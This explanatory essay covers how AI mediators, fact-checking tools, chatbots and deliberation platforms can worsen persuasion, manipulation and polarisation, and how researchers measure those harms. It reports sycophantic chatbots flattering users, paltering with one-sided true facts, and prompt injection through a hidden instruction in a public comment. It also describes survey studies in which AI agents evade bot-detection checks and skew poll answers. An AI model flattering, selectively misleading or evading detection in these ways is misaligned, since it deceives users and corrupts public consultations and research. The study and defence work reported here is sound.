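# How AI tools for group reasoning and coordination can worsen persuasion, manipulation and polarisation

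## The tools, what they promise, and the three harms at issue

Collective epistemics is the way a group or a society works out what is true and whom to trust. Newspapers, courts, scientific journals and office gossip all contribute to it, and in the past few years AI systems have begun to as well. Some are coordination tools, which help people find agreements, settle disputes, meet allies or check that the other side is keeping a deal. Others sort information by answering questions, adding context to misleading posts or choosing what appears in a feed. People build these systems in the hope that groups will reason better and quarrel less. But the systems can also shift opinions in a direction nobody asked for, deceive the people who rely on them, or deepen existing public divisions.

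Gathering views is the simplest of the jobs they do. A city that wants to know what residents think of a new tram line can put the question on Pol.is, an open-source platform where people write short statements and vote on one another's, while software groups the participants who vote alike. Someone then has to write down what the group thinks, and an AI mediator can do that: it takes in several people's views and proposes text or a deal meant to suit them all. Neighbours who cannot agree on rules for a shared garden might each type in a paragraph and get back a draft. Once somebody offers that draft as the neighbours' shared view, it is a group statement. (The best-known mediator, Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, drafts statements on political questions.)

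Community Notes on X is a familiar example of a tool that labels claims. Volunteers write short, sourced corrections to posts they think are misleading, other volunteers rate the corrections, and a note appears under the post only if enough raters with different political outlooks find it helpful. Since late 2025, according to the R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes*, AI accounts have written notes too, and the same human raters judge them. Other tools answer questions, such as when a voter asks a chatbot what a ballot measure would do. Ranking algorithms choose which posts people see in their feeds, though few people think about them. An AI delegate (an agent that speaks, votes or bargains for a person or organisation) might negotiate the rent with a landlord's delegate.

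### What cheap checking could do

The most detailed optimistic case is *Design Sketches* (2025), an essay on collective epistemics that Oly Sourbut, Owen Cotton-Barratt and Lizka Vaintrob wrote for the research organisation Forethought. They propose five tools.

"Community notes for everything" would extend X's system to the rest of the web. A reader who meets a doubtful claim on any page would see a small card with context if a large consensus of readers would find it helpful. Classifiers would predict that consensus, so that a card could appear before the ratings came in. "Rhetoric highlighting" software breaks a text into claims, fetches the works it cites, and underlines loaded language, selective quotation and misreported sources. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) applies a similar idea to chatbots, with an interface that exposes manipulative tactics in a language model's output.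 "Reliability tracking" would sample a public figure's past statements, compare factual claims with primary sources, predictions with events and promises with deeds, and show readers the record.

"Epistemic virtue evals" are tests of the AI systems themselves. In a flip test, an evaluator changes only the company or ideology attached to a position and checks whether the model's answer changes. Other tests measure calibration (whether events a model gives a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time) or sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. "Provenance tracing", the most ambitious of the five, would let a reader follow any claim through its chain of citations to the original data, with a reliability score for each link.

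The authors see few technical obstacles and support this with rough cost estimates. Covering one tweet might take 1,000 tokens (word fragments, the unit by which AI companies charge) and cost between one and ten cents, which is trivial for a post with thousands of readers. Highlighting costs more. If a person reads 30 pages an hour, at 20 sentences a page, and each sentence takes five model calls of 1,000 tokens, the tool uses three million tokens an hour, which costs at least a dollar and perhaps hundreds. The authors worry more about adoption than price. The tools do the most good if they reach many people, but most people won't look for them, so the authors suggest building them into existing platforms or selling them to experts others rely on.

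They expect most of the benefit to come from speakers, who would behave differently if they knew their lies would be detected. The argument relies on the idea of an equilibrium, a pattern of behaviour that persists because each person does best by continuing it as long as the others do. In a high-honesty equilibrium, people expect public statements to be true, disapprove of exceptions and find it worthwhile to investigate suspicious ones, so honesty is usually the best policy. In a low-honesty equilibrium, lies are so common that they draw little reaction. Lying is then often to the speaker's advantage, and most people lose track of whom to trust.

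A rough inequality shows how easy checking might move a society from low honesty to high. Suppose a speaker gains G from a lie, other people catch it with probability p, and the speaker loses L if exposed. Lying benefits the speaker on average when G > p × L. As an invented example, let G be 10 and L be 20. If p rises from 0.1 to 0.4, the expected loss rises from 2 to 8, which is still less than the gain. At 0.6 the expected loss is 12, so lying is no longer worthwhile. Once lies become rare, each one causes more of a scandal, and if L rises to 60, a p of only 0.2 keeps speakers honest. On this reading, weak checking achieves very little, but strong checking may make a society more honest even after the checking weakens.

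The inequality leaves out everything else a speaker can do, on which there is some evidence. Mattozzi, Nocito and Sobbrio (2026), in *Fact-Checking Politicians*, worked with a leading fact-checking organisation to correct Italian politicians in public. According to Guriev (2023), who discussed an early version of the study, it followed 55 mid-level politicians over sixteen weeks, of whom 10 received corrections and 45 served as controls. The corrected politicians made fewer false statements, and the effect lasted several weeks. They did not make more true statements, but tended to say nothing or to say things that nobody could verify. Ten politicians is a small group, and occasional corrections by one organisation are very different from a checker on every page, but the result fits the inequality well enough, since the corrections made checkable lies riskier without making vague statements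 riskier.

Ordinary users also react to exposure. Researchers at the University of Rochester found that X users were 32 percent more likely to delete a post if its correction was public than if the note stayed private. Deleting a post removes a falsehood but doesn't add anything true. So the evidence supports the honesty argument's first claim, that speakers respond to checking, better than its second, that they respond by becoming informative. Forethought anticipated some of this. Its essay said that AI could also make the situation much worse, and left the risks for a later article. *The good, the bad and the ugly* accepts that politicians would respond to the highlighters with subtler language, but still expects a strongly positive net effect.

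### Deliberation for more than a few hundred people

Forethought's five proposals mostly help people judge what others tell them. *Position: AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (Enríquez, Pei and Pentland, 2026) focuses instead on deliberation, which is structured discussion in which people give one another reasons. It cites many studies in which deliberation left participants better informed, more moderate and less hostile to the other side. But a deliberative poll needs trained facilitators, careful sampling and a venue, which limits it to a few hundred people, and a citizens' assembly usually has between 50 and 200.

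They argue that AI could lower the cost at several points. A model can prompt participants to spell out the reasons behind their first reactions. It can sort and summarise thousands of comments, which would otherwise take a team of facilitators, and it can check civility and stop a few loud people from taking over. Most of the cost of adding a participant is then computing. Enríquez and colleagues call the obstacles "frictions". These include overload, motivated reasoning, dislike between the camps, platforms that reward whoever posts most, and advertising income that depends on keeping people scrolling.

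They also set limits on the software, which should preserve people's agency, encourage mutual respect, give everyone an equal chance to contribute, and add to what citizens do without doing it for them. The last limit leads to a distinction that matters for every AI mediator, between software that finds agreement among statements people wrote themselves and software that writes the agreement. Enríquez and colleagues favour the first kind, because a machine-written consensus could replace the discussion that would have made people accept it.

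The paper's title claims more than its evidence supports. The paper itself says that the parts can work in carefully designed settings, but that nobody has shown them to work reliably across deployments. It lists several problems, including sycophancy and summaries that under-represent minority views and change with the order in which comments arrive. In the experiments it cites, flattering chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain. Participants also judged a chatbot that agreed with them to be unbiased and one that disagreed to be biased, although the two were equally biased in opposite directions. If that holds generally, user satisfaction is a nearly useless test of whether a tool is fair.

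### Earlier warnings

Worries about persuasive AI are older than most of these tools. When OpenAI's language model GPT-3 was new, Daniel Kokotajlo speculated about "persuasion tools", from better-targeted propaganda to chatbots that coach one person on how to win over another. Kokotajlo expected slow progress and improving defences, but thought even a modest decline in public reasoning would be dangerous, because a society that reasons worse is worse at noticing all its other problems. Beth Barnes saw part of the risk in how models are trained. Developers can cheaply ask raters whether a text persuaded them, but need experts to find out whether it was correct, so ordinary commercial training may favour persuasiveness over accuracy even when nobody intends to produce propaganda.

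In *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (Forethought, 2024), Lukas Finnveden discussed both essays and recast the worry as a question of how good AI is at persuading people of true things, relative to how good it is at persuading people of anything. A large gap in favour of truth would make persuasive AI much less alarming. Finnveden cited one evaluation in which the models of the time seemed significantly better at arguing for truths. The essay also argues that the problem is urgent because early mistakes could be hard to reverse. People who reason badly have trouble telling good methods from bad ones, and so have trouble choosing better tools.

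### Persuasion, manipulation and two kinds of polarisation

Persuasion is changing what someone believes or wants through communication, whether or not the means are fair. Some writers use the word only for fair means. Jones and Bergen (2024), in *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, use the wide sense because a person or model told to change someone's mind will probably mix sound reasons with tricks, so experiments tend to measure both at once.

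Manipulation is influence that works by deceiving people or getting round their judgement, often without their noticing. Philosophers have tried to define it as influence that bypasses reason, as trickery and as pressure, but each definition misses some cases. People sometimes notice that they are being manipulated. *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018, revised March 2026) gives the example of a teenager who nags a parent for a new phone. The parent knows exactly what the teenager is doing, and most people would still call it manipulative.

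Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) distinguish two harms of manipulation in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*. Process harm comes from the attempt itself, which disrespects a person's ability to decide. Outcome harm occurs only if the attempt succeeds and the new belief or action is bad for that person. The EU's AI Act focuses mainly on outcomes, banning manipulative techniques only where they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. The distinction matters in practice. In nine studies with 10,101 people, Akbulut and colleagues found that how often a model used manipulative tactics did not consistently predict how successfully it changed beliefs and behaviour.

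Issue polarisation is how far apart people's positions on a question are, and how much they cluster at opposite ends. Measuring distance alone can miss the clustering. On a scale from 0 to 100, a public spread evenly from end to end has a standard deviation of about 29, and so does a public with half its members at 21 and half at 79, but only the second has two camps. Affective polarisation is how much people dislike and distrust the other political side, and it can change independently of issue polarisation. A good discussion may leave every opinion about the tram line unchanged and still make opponents think better of one another. Partisans already overestimate how extreme their opponents are, as Enríquez and colleagues note, and a feed that shows each side the other's most extreme members could deepen the dislike without changing anyone's views on policy.

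Persuasion and polarisation are harmful when a tool that people think is neutral moves them towards one side, or when division results from a distorted picture. They can also be harmless. For example, a note that corrects a false rumour persuades its readers, and residents who learn the tram's true cost may find that they disagree more than they thought.

### Two hard cases

Suppose a resident asks a chatbot about the tram line and gets six true facts in its favour and none against. Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2017), in *Artful Paltering*, call this paltering when people do it. They define paltering as the active use of truthful statements to give a misleading impression, and class it as a form of deception distinct from both stating a falsehood and passively leaving something out. Jones and Bergen are less sure; the selective use of facts is their example of a case where there may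 be no clear line between rational and manipulative persuasion. The experiments by Akbulut and colleagues show how ordinary the practice can look. Their control group read information cards instead of talking to an AI, and the researchers measured the chatbot's influence against this baseline, even though they had picked cards that favoured one option.

The same six facts on a campaign leaflet would be open persuasion, since everyone knows that a leaflet argues for a side. When they come from a tool that promises to inform, they bypass the reader's judgement in a way that is hard to catch, because each fact is correct and the fault lies in what is missing. This is manipulation if the operator arranged the selection, but the reader ends up with the same distorted picture if the model dropped the objections by accident. Jones and Bergen deal with this by leaving intention out of their basic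 definition of deception, because researchers dispute whether language models have intentions. They call it deception when a system induces false beliefs, and "strategic deception" when it does so selectively, in response to rewards or instructions.

The other hard case is a helpful nudge that the user does not notice. A nudge steers a choice without forcing it. The standard examples are a cafeteria manager who puts the healthier food at eye level and a surgeon who speaks of a 90% survival rate instead of a 10% fatality rate. Deliberation platforms can also nudge users through the order of comments, which few people would notice. Enríquez and colleagues cite a study in which participants felt better represented, and thought the procedure fairer, when the comments started with views like their own and moved to views unlike them.

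One prominent theory defines manipulation as hidden influence, which would include ordering comments to sway readers without their noticing. Akbulut and colleagues would disagree, since they treat nudging, which changes how choices are laid out, as separate from manipulation. Defenders of nudges add that comments have to appear in some order, so someone may as well choose a good one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that a passenger in a packed subway car cannot help bumping into people, but this does not excuse deliberately bumping a rival for a job out of the door just as it closes. Philosophers do not agree on which psychological mechanisms make a nudge manipulative.

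Someone assessing a tool could reasonably start by asking whether participants would mind if they found out how it was influencing them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) similarly describes rational persuasion as honest argument that leads people to "authentically endorse" their new beliefs. But disclosure is not enough. Enríquez and colleagues observe that a manipulative system could be fully transparent about its mechanisms and still undermine deliberation. It also matters whether the nudge helps people understand the issue better or only makes them feel more comfortable. Ordering comments passes this test if it helps residents take in opposing views, but fails if it merely makes them feel heard by a council that has already signed the contract, even if the designer meant well.

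### Three routes to harm

The tram consultation can go wrong in different ways. In the simplest case, the tool fails at its job, though nobody intends it to. The summarising model reduces wheelchair users' objections to "some concerns about access", and officials read the summary as agreement. The result is a false consensus, meaning apparent agreement that the people concerned do not share.

Someone can also game the tool. A construction firm might invent five hundred residents who favour trams, or post a comment containing a hidden instruction to the summarising model (prompt injection). The software may then be working as its designers intended, but on input supplied by a cheat.

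The tool can also work well for the wrong person. In this case, every participant is real and the map of opinion is accurate, but the mayor's campaign uses the map to learn which groups are wavering and which argument would move each of them. Tools for making deals carry the same risk, because they could help companies coordinate to fix prices. This is one reason Forethought, in *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech*, backs only carefully chosen, "defence-favoured" designs, meaning those whose spread helps people who guard against abuse more than people who commit it.

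The routes need different remedies, and a remedy for one can make another worse. Greater accuracy fixes a bad summary, but it does little about the five hundred invented residents, since a faithful summary of fake comments is still misleading. It also gives the mayor's campaign a more accurate picture of what residents think. Identity checks would keep out the fake residents but could reveal to the campaign exactly who holds which view.

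A sycophantic chatbot is one borderline case. It fails a user who wanted to test an opinion, but it may serve its owner if revenue depends on how long people stay. Whether the flattery is a defect or a business model depends on whether the company looked for the problem and what it did when fixing it drove users away. Feeds can have the same conflict, and Forethought's *Design sketches for a more sensible world* (2026) describes a recommender that aims at what users endorse in the long term instead of what keeps them engaged now.

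## Measuring whether a tool makes things worse

Before testing whether a tool does harm, assessors have to decide which outcome to measure, what to compare the tool with, how long to wait before measuring again, and whose interests count. If they decide after seeing the results, they can nearly always find a combination of choices that makes the tool look good. Many researchers therefore preregister their studies, publishing the main measure and the planned analysis before they collect data.

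### Choices to make before the test

The outcome measured has to match the harm in question, because counting manipulative tactics and counting changed minds can give different results. Akbulut and colleagues tested chatbots in conversations about public policy. A chatbot told to manipulate used manipulative tactics in 30.3% of its replies, compared with 8.8% for one given only a hidden goal, but the two did not differ significantly in how often they changed people's minds.

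A tool's measured effect depends on what the people without it do instead. In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, Li, Qian and colleagues (2026) had 1,173 Americans discuss a policy in groups of three. Beforehand, some spent seven minutes with a chatbot that asked them to examine their own reasoning, some answered similar questions in writing, and some watched an unrelated video. The writing exercise left people with slightly more extreme positions than the video did. A chatbot that had no effect could therefore seem to moderate opinion if an assessor compared it only with the writing exercise.

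A council that would otherwise hire a facilitator should compare the tool with one. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (2026), by Tessler, Evans and colleagues, describes a test in which the Habermas Machine competed with human mediators. A council that now relies on an online comment form should use the form as its baseline, since a tool can be worse than a skilled person and still better than what residents have. For similar reasons, Kim, Seckin and colleagues, in *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026), compared several kinds of political chat with a baseline chat in which a member of one's own party agrees, because most political talk is like that.

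A tool also looks weaker when it is compared with a more persuasive alternative. In the health experiments by Akbulut and colleagues, the control group's information cards were unusually persuasive, perhaps because the researchers presented them as reviews from focus groups. The chatbot's measured influence was smaller in these experiments than in those on finance or public policy.

A tool's measured effect can depend heavily on how long after use it is measured. In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (Lira Luttges, Castelo and colleagues, 2026), Democrats talked for five minutes with a chatbot playing a typical Republican. Right afterwards, they felt 9.75 points warmer towards Republicans, on a scale from 0 to 100, than people who had chatted about cats and dogs. A week later, the gap was about one point in the preregistered analysis, which could have been chance,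 though about a fifth of the effect remained in an analysis based on ranks. Kim and colleagues waited at least four weeks, and all but one of their effects had gone. Harmful influence may fade as quickly, but it could still affect a vote held the next morning. It is therefore sensible to measure the effect after about as long as people would normally wait between using the tool and acting on what they took from it.

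The way a tool combines people's scores affects whose interests count. Suppose five neighbours score two drafts of the garden rules out of ten. The first draft gets 9, 9, 9, 9 and 1, and the second gets 6 from everyone. The first is more divisive but has the higher average, 7.4 to 6. The second wins if drafts are ranked by their lowest score. Tessler and colleagues say that researchers tried both kinds of method in a predecessor of the Habermas Machine, and that scoring by strength of feeling rewards people who exaggerate.

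A tool may also affect people who don't use it. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (2026), Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues asked British adults to write about politics with and without AI help, then showed the writing to other people. Readers rated the AI-assisted writers as more extreme, by 4.5 points out of 100. Asking the writers whether they were satisfied would miss this, because it is the readers who get a wrong idea of what other people think.

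### What happened to people's positions

The basic measure of persuasion is the average change in opinion among people who used the tool, minus the change in a randomly chosen control group. The subtraction is necessary because opinions can also change without the tool. In the study by Li and colleagues, participants moved about a third of a point, on a seven-point scale, against police use of live facial recognition. They moved in the same direction whether they talked to the chatbot or watched the video, so comparing only the chatbot users' opinions before and after would have made the chatbot seem responsible for a shift that also happened without it.

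Measures of spread also need a control group, because without one a tool that has no effect could appear to reduce polarisation. *Beyond Polarization* (Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues, 2026) analysed two large online deliberative polls, held in 2022 and 2023. The control groups received no briefing, held no discussion and answered the same survey twice. The variance of their answers (the square of the standard deviation) still typically fell by 6.8% in one poll and 5.8% in the other.

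This example shows what spread does not measure. Five residents rate the tram line from 0 to 100, then use one of three imaginary tools.

| | Scores | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 10, 30, 50, 70, 90 | 50 | 28 |
| After tool A | 30, 40, 50, 60, 70 | 50 | 14 |
| After tool B | 50, 60, 70, 80, 90 | 70 | 14 |
| After tool C | 20, 20, 50, 80, 80 | 50 | 27 |

Falling polarisation can hide steering. Tools A and B both halved the spread, so an assessor who looked only at polarisation would rate them equally, but B also moved the mean 20 points towards supporting the tram. Under B, the tram's strongest opponent went from 10 to 50 while its strongest supporter stayed at 90.

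A shift in the mean does not prove manipulation, though. If residents had believed that the tram would cost twice its real price, and they learned the correct figure from tool B, their support for the tram should rise. To distinguish manipulation from good information, an evaluator has to read the tool's messages to residents, check whether they left out objections to the tram, and test whether the tool makes an equally strong case for the tram's opponents when the facts favour them.

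Li and colleagues ran a real version of this comparison. During the discussion, the gap between a group's most extreme members shrank by 0.56 points after the chatbot, 0.45 after the writing exercise and 0.37 after the video. The direction of opinion change did not differ between the conditions. Their chatbot resembled tool A on these two measures.

Tool C splits the residents into two camps, but the spread barely changes. *The Wasserstein Bipolarization Index* (2024) explains more generally that when neighbouring opinions merge, variance falls even though clustering has increased. Researchers often use the bimodality coefficient to detect camps. In large samples it is roughly (skewness² + 1) / kurtosis, where skewness measures how lopsided the distribution is and kurtosis how heavy its tails are. Two equal camps score 1 and an even spread scores about 0.56. Because skewness raises the score,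 a lopsided public can look divided, as *Quantifying Polarization* (2025) found in tests on synthetic data. For example, a town where most residents like the tram and a few dislike it might appear split in two. Plotting the answers is an easy way to check.

These numbers don't show who changed places with whom, so Goyal and colleagues add Kendall's tau, which compares every pair of people before and after. Tau is the share of pairs in which the more favourable person stayed more favourable, minus the share in which the two swapped. Five people make ten pairs, so a single swap gives 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. Tools A and B both score 1 because everyone keeps their place in the order, which Goyal and colleagues regard as a possible sign of conformity. Real discussion changed the order more. In the 2022 poll, the median tau was 0.248 among those who deliberated and 0.296 among controls. The low figure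 for controls suggests noise, since people who answer carelessly also swap places, so only the difference from the control group is meaningful.

The assessor also has to ask about the right issues. *What Societies Are Polarized About* (Ibrahim, Omari and Kaufman, 2026) combined surveys of 2.13 million people in 155 countries. Iraq is among the least divided countries on social questions (15th percentile) but among the most divided on commitment to democracy (88th), so a test built around Western social issues would miss the division a tool might worsen there. The paper also found that the correlation between social and economic views is 0.54 in the United States, but the median across 96 countries is 0.01. A tool could align people's views on separate issues with a party's without changing the spread of opinion on any single issue, and only a survey that asks each person about several issues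 would detect this.

### Feelings, accuracy and awareness

Researchers usually measure affective polarisation with a feeling thermometer, on which people rate each party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). The common index subtracts a person's rating of the other party from their rating of their own, so it falls if they warm to the other party or cool towards their own. Kim and colleagues gave 1,983 Americans a chatbot that posed as a member of either party and either agreed or disagreed with them. When the chatbot posed as a member of the other party and agreed, the index fell by 5.3 points relative to the baseline, mostly because people warmed to the other party. When it posed as a member of their own party and disagreed, the index fell by 3.1 points, mostly because people cooled towards their own party. An assessor should report both ratings, because few people would want a tool that lowers the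 index by making people like their own party less.

Accuracy means both that the tool's statements are true and that users end up with truer beliefs, and a tool can achieve one without the other. The six true but one-sided facts about the tram, for example, would pass a claim-by-claim check but could still mislead users. Lira Luttges and colleagues found that an inaccurate chatbot can leave users with more accurate beliefs. Their chatbot played a Republican but was less friendly to green products than real Republicans are (3.08 against 3.73 on a five-point scale). Democrats had started with an even less accurate picture, so their guesses about Republicans were better after ten minutes with the chatbot. Republicans already understood Democrats fairly well on this subject and gained less from talking to an imitation Democrat. This part of the study had no control group, so some of the improvement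 may have come from answering the questions twice.

It is worth asking users whether they noticed any influence, but their answers are unreliable. In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat (2026) interviewed 19 people who had written with AI suggestions and analysed 1,291 writing sessions. The writers did not notice the AI's influence and felt in full control because they could always edit the text. Users who report no influence may therefore have been influenced without noticing.

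Endorsement is even harder to measure, because people's principles and choices can conflict. The writers studied by Röttger and colleagues disliked the idea of AI making their politics look more extreme, rating it 35 out of 100 for acceptability. Yet they preferred the AI's paragraph to their own 63% of the time. In a follow-up study, warning writers about the distortion beforehand made no reliable difference. Writers may accept the distortion in exchange for clearer prose, or a general warning may not help them see it in a particular paragraph. Showing writers how readers judged their two versions and then asking them again would help to separate these explanations.

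### Whether agreement should count as success

In the Noema essay *Democracy Needs Friction To Function*, Wichers objects to how designers choose these measures. The Habermas Machine's makers built it to bring people together and then treated convergence as evidence that deliberation had worked. According to Wichers, they had decided "before anyone logged on" that democracy aims at consensus.

The essay draws on the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who held that some values, such as liberty and equality, conflict in ways that careful listening cannot reconcile. On this view, democracy's achievement is that people who lose keep their rights as an opposition and can reopen the question later. The losing side gets nothing comparable from an algorithm that optimises for agreement. Wichers thinks a better objective would not solve the problem, because any objective puts some values ahead of others.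 A December 2024 critique in Communications of the ACM made the related point that newer theories of deliberative democracy put more weight on pluralism and dissent.

Convergence can be one measure among several, and more of it is not necessarily better. Li and colleagues also measured empathy with opponents and the quality of the discussion, which was higher after the chatbot than after the video or the writing exercise. The same language model, Google's Gemma 4, ran the chatbot and scored the discussions, so a style that the chatbot had encouraged could have raised the scores, although checks by another model and by people supported them. In the 2022 poll that Goyal and colleagues studied, variance in answers rose on 28 of 71 questions after deliberation, compared with 2 among controls. A designer who measured only convergence would have to count deliberation on those 28 questions as a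 failure, even if people understood the issues better afterwards.

Extra measures answer the objection to the tests better than the objection to the tools, because they do not change what a system was built to produce. Tessler and colleagues point out that designers can change how their mediator combines predicted preferences, for example to give minorities more weight. This changes who shapes the common statement, but the group still ends up with a single statement. Wichers does not object to AI that maps a disagreement and leaves the decision to politics. A fair test of a mediator would count "we still disagree, and here is why" as a good result, and check whether each side can correctly describe the other's reasons.

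### DeliberationBench

Most of these measures show how far opinion moved, but not whether it moved for good reasons. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) proposes deliberative polls as the standard. In such a poll, a representative sample of citizens answers a survey, reads balanced briefing materials, talks in small groups, questions competing experts and answers the survey again. People who disagree about taxes might still agree that this is a fair way to change one's mind. If a chatbot shifts opinion in the same direction as the poll did, its influence is easier to defend.

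The researchers took 65 proposals on 12 topics from four American polls held between 2019 and 2023, covering taxes and benefits, climate and energy, voting rules, and chatbots. They recruited 4,088 Americans and randomly assigned each to a topic and to one of six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek V3.1. Three-quarters discussed their topic with the model, which was not instructed to persuade them, and the rest chatted about travel. The policy conversations lasted ten minutes on average.

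About 44% of those who discussed policy said the conversation had changed their views. Individual answers moved by an average of 0.94 points out of 10 on the general political questions and 1.30 on the chatbot questions, though some of that is the random variation expected when people answer the same question twice. Proposals that had gained support in the deliberative polls tended to gain it after the AI conversations too, and the association was statistically significant for both sets of questions. Hewitt and colleagues found no such association among people who had talked about travel, which suggests that discussing the topic produced it.

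The standard deviation of opinions rose by about 0.1 points after the AI conversations, whereas it had fallen by 0.13 points in the polls. The gap between Democrats and Republicans narrowed by 0.31 points in the polls and did not measurably change with AI. Hewitt and colleagues suggest sycophancy as a possible cause, since a chatbot may contradict people less than a room of strangers would, but they did not test this. The evidence that AI increased polarisation is weak, because the rise in standard deviation did not differ significantly from the change in the control group (p = 0.07). Part of the polls' advantage may also come from asking people the same questions more than once. In the 2023 poll on chatbots, which Goyal and colleagues analysed across four countries, variance fell by 9.3% among people who deliberated and by 5.8% among people who did not.

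The six models had very similar effects on opinion, although users rated them quite differently for accuracy and enjoyment. This is another reason not to judge a tool by user satisfaction.

Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge several limits. Opinions can shift in the same direction as in a poll, but for different reasons. The standard is not perfectly neutral, because experts choose what goes into the briefing materials, and it relies on a Western idea of democracy and on American participants. Polls also go out of date, which is why the benchmark leaves out immigration. Finally, a model might do better than a poll by supplying a fact that the briefing lacked, but it would score worse for doing so.

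An association across 65 proposals can also stay positive when a model shifts opinion strongly in the wrong direction on one of them, and that one may be the proposal the model's owner cares about. Hewitt and colleagues recommend investigating large divergences one by one, and consider those that would benefit the model's maker especially worrying. They also advise against using the benchmark as a training target. Rewarding a model for reproducing the polls' results would train it to move opinion towards particular outcomes, and it could learn to do that through flattery or selective facts as easily as through good reasons.

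## Gathering people's views: fake participants and distorted input

Comparing opinions before and after people use a tool makes sense only if real people gave both sets of answers. Tools that sum up what a group thinks also need input from real people. Suppose 300 residents comment on the tram line, 120 in favour and 180 against, and a construction firm adds 100 fake supporters. Even an accurate summary of the comments will then show 55% in favour.

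The effort of submitting a view used to give public bodies some protection from being overwhelmed. Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues, in *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems*, describe this effort as an implicit filter that keeps the number of submissions within what staff can read. Officials could also treat a long, well-argued letter as a rough sign that its writer knew or cared a good deal about the subject. A language model can now produce thousands of different, plausible letters for almost nothing. Even if a real resident sends each one, officials can no longer infer much about the sender from the quality of the writing.

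The effort of writing was never a very good filter. After the 2020 US election, even without advanced AI, activists sent local offices so many public records requests that Maricopa County, Arizona, had to take staff away from running elections. Effort also keeps out people who have little time or write poorly, and a chatbot that helps them comment is useful to them. Easily produced text does harm mainly when officials, or the tools they use, still use volume and fluency to measure public feeling.

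### Invented participants

*The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (Westwood, 2025) describes a program that fills in online surveys by itself. One part reads the questions and enters the answers, with human-like pauses, mouse movements and typing errors. The other part, OpenAI's model o4-mini, chooses the answers based on an invented person's age, income, education, state and party, and a record of that person's earlier answers. The program failed only 10 of 6,000 attention checks, the questions that survey firms use to catch bots and careless people. It also declined 97.7% of the tasks meant to expose it because they are easy for a language model but hard for most people, such as writing code in Fortran.

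A short instruction to favour one party was enough to bias the answers. The share of fake respondents who backed the Republican candidate for president in 2028 rose from 38% to 97%, or fell to 1% when the instruction favoured the Democrats. The party they said they belonged to hardly changed, so a pollster who checked the sample's party balance would not have noticed the bias. Westwood also calculated that between 10 and 52 fake respondents could have changed which candidate was ahead in seven national polls from the last week of the 2024 presidential campaign, which averaged about 1,600 respondents each. So few were needed because the leads were small. A one-point lead in a poll of 1,600 is 16 people, so 17 extra respondents who all choose the other candidate would reverse it.

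This was a calculation about polls and did not involve attacking a real one. In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) object that completing a survey from a link is much easier than staying in a managed panel, where the company tracks each member's identity, devices and past answers. The journal that had published Westwood's study rejected their reply, and two of the five authors have worked for or advised Prolific, a company that runs such a panel. Their point is still fair, and Westwood accepts part of it, agreeing that an attacker would need accounts and that the panel would have to pick those accounts for the survey.

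Estimates of how many fake participants are already in surveys vary widely. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* describes a Prolific-funded study that flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies, but about 16% of 400 responses from Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Westwood objected that outsiders cannot check Prolific's detector.

In *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) published tests for detecting AI agents in surveys. They gave a survey containing 12 of the tests to 893 people on seven platforms, 211 people in person, and a range of AI agents. More than 16% of the in-person group failed some of the tests. Without that comparison, those tests would have looked like excellent bot detectors. Zhang and colleagues kept the five tests that many agents failed but almost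 no people did. The best one checked for unusual typing, such as an oddly even rhythm or too few keystrokes. Only 2.4% of the in-person group failed any of the five, compared with 6% of respondents on Prolific and 41% on Mechanical Turk. Some of those who failed may have been people who looked up answers or pasted them in.

Zhang and colleagues also asked an expert who knew all the tests to build an agent that could pass them. The agent passed every test it tried to pass, but it cost $6.23 per survey, and participants earned $1. The researchers find this reassuring because nobody could make money that way. It is less reassuring about political manipulation, which doesn't need to make a profit. At that price, the 52 fake participants in Westwood's hardest case would cost $324, which any campaign could afford if it could also get 52 accounts accepted.

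For now, most of the people who use these agents probably just want the fee. Tchernichovski and Jacoby (2026) point out in *From authenticity ecosystems to human–AI hybrid societies* that the agents still make the data less reliable, since an agent can write fluently about a shampoo it has never used. Agents may also give researchers the answers they hope for. When Westwood's program took part in a replication of a well-known experiment on support for military strikes, it usually guessed the hypothesis, and the effect was 22 percentage points larger than in the original. A trial of an AI mediator on an online panel could go wrong in the same way if fake participants reported that the mediator had brought them closer together.

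Real participants may also submit opinions that aren't their own. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* reports a pilot study on Prolific in which 45% of participants copied or pasted text on a page with an open question. Some of the opinions they submitted may have come from a chatbot.

A sudden jump in responses is often the first sign of invented participants. *Safeguarding Data Integrity in Online Podiatry Research* describes a 2025 survey for which the researchers expected about 60 responses. They had 32 after three weeks, and in the fourth week the total jumped to 2,334. They suspected that most of these responses involved AI. Genuine campaigns also cause jumps, so a jump is a reason to check responses more closely but doesn't by itself justify deleting any.

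### A consultation in Southern California

In June 2025, the board that regulates air quality around Los Angeles voted 7–5 against rules that would have phased down gas heaters. It had received more than 20,000 comments opposing the rules, though most items on its agenda attract fewer than ten. A Los Angeles Times investigation traced the comments to CiviClick, a company that advertises an AI-powered platform for advocacy campaigns.

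Takemura reports in *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* that several messages under different names came from one email address, and that another thanked the agency's director for opposing a rule his staff had written. The agency wrote to 172 of the supposed senders. Five replied, and three of them knew nothing about the letters. People who had just discovered a letter in their name may have been especially likely to answer, so these replies do not show that 60% of all the comments were false. The agency drew no conclusion about the whole batch.

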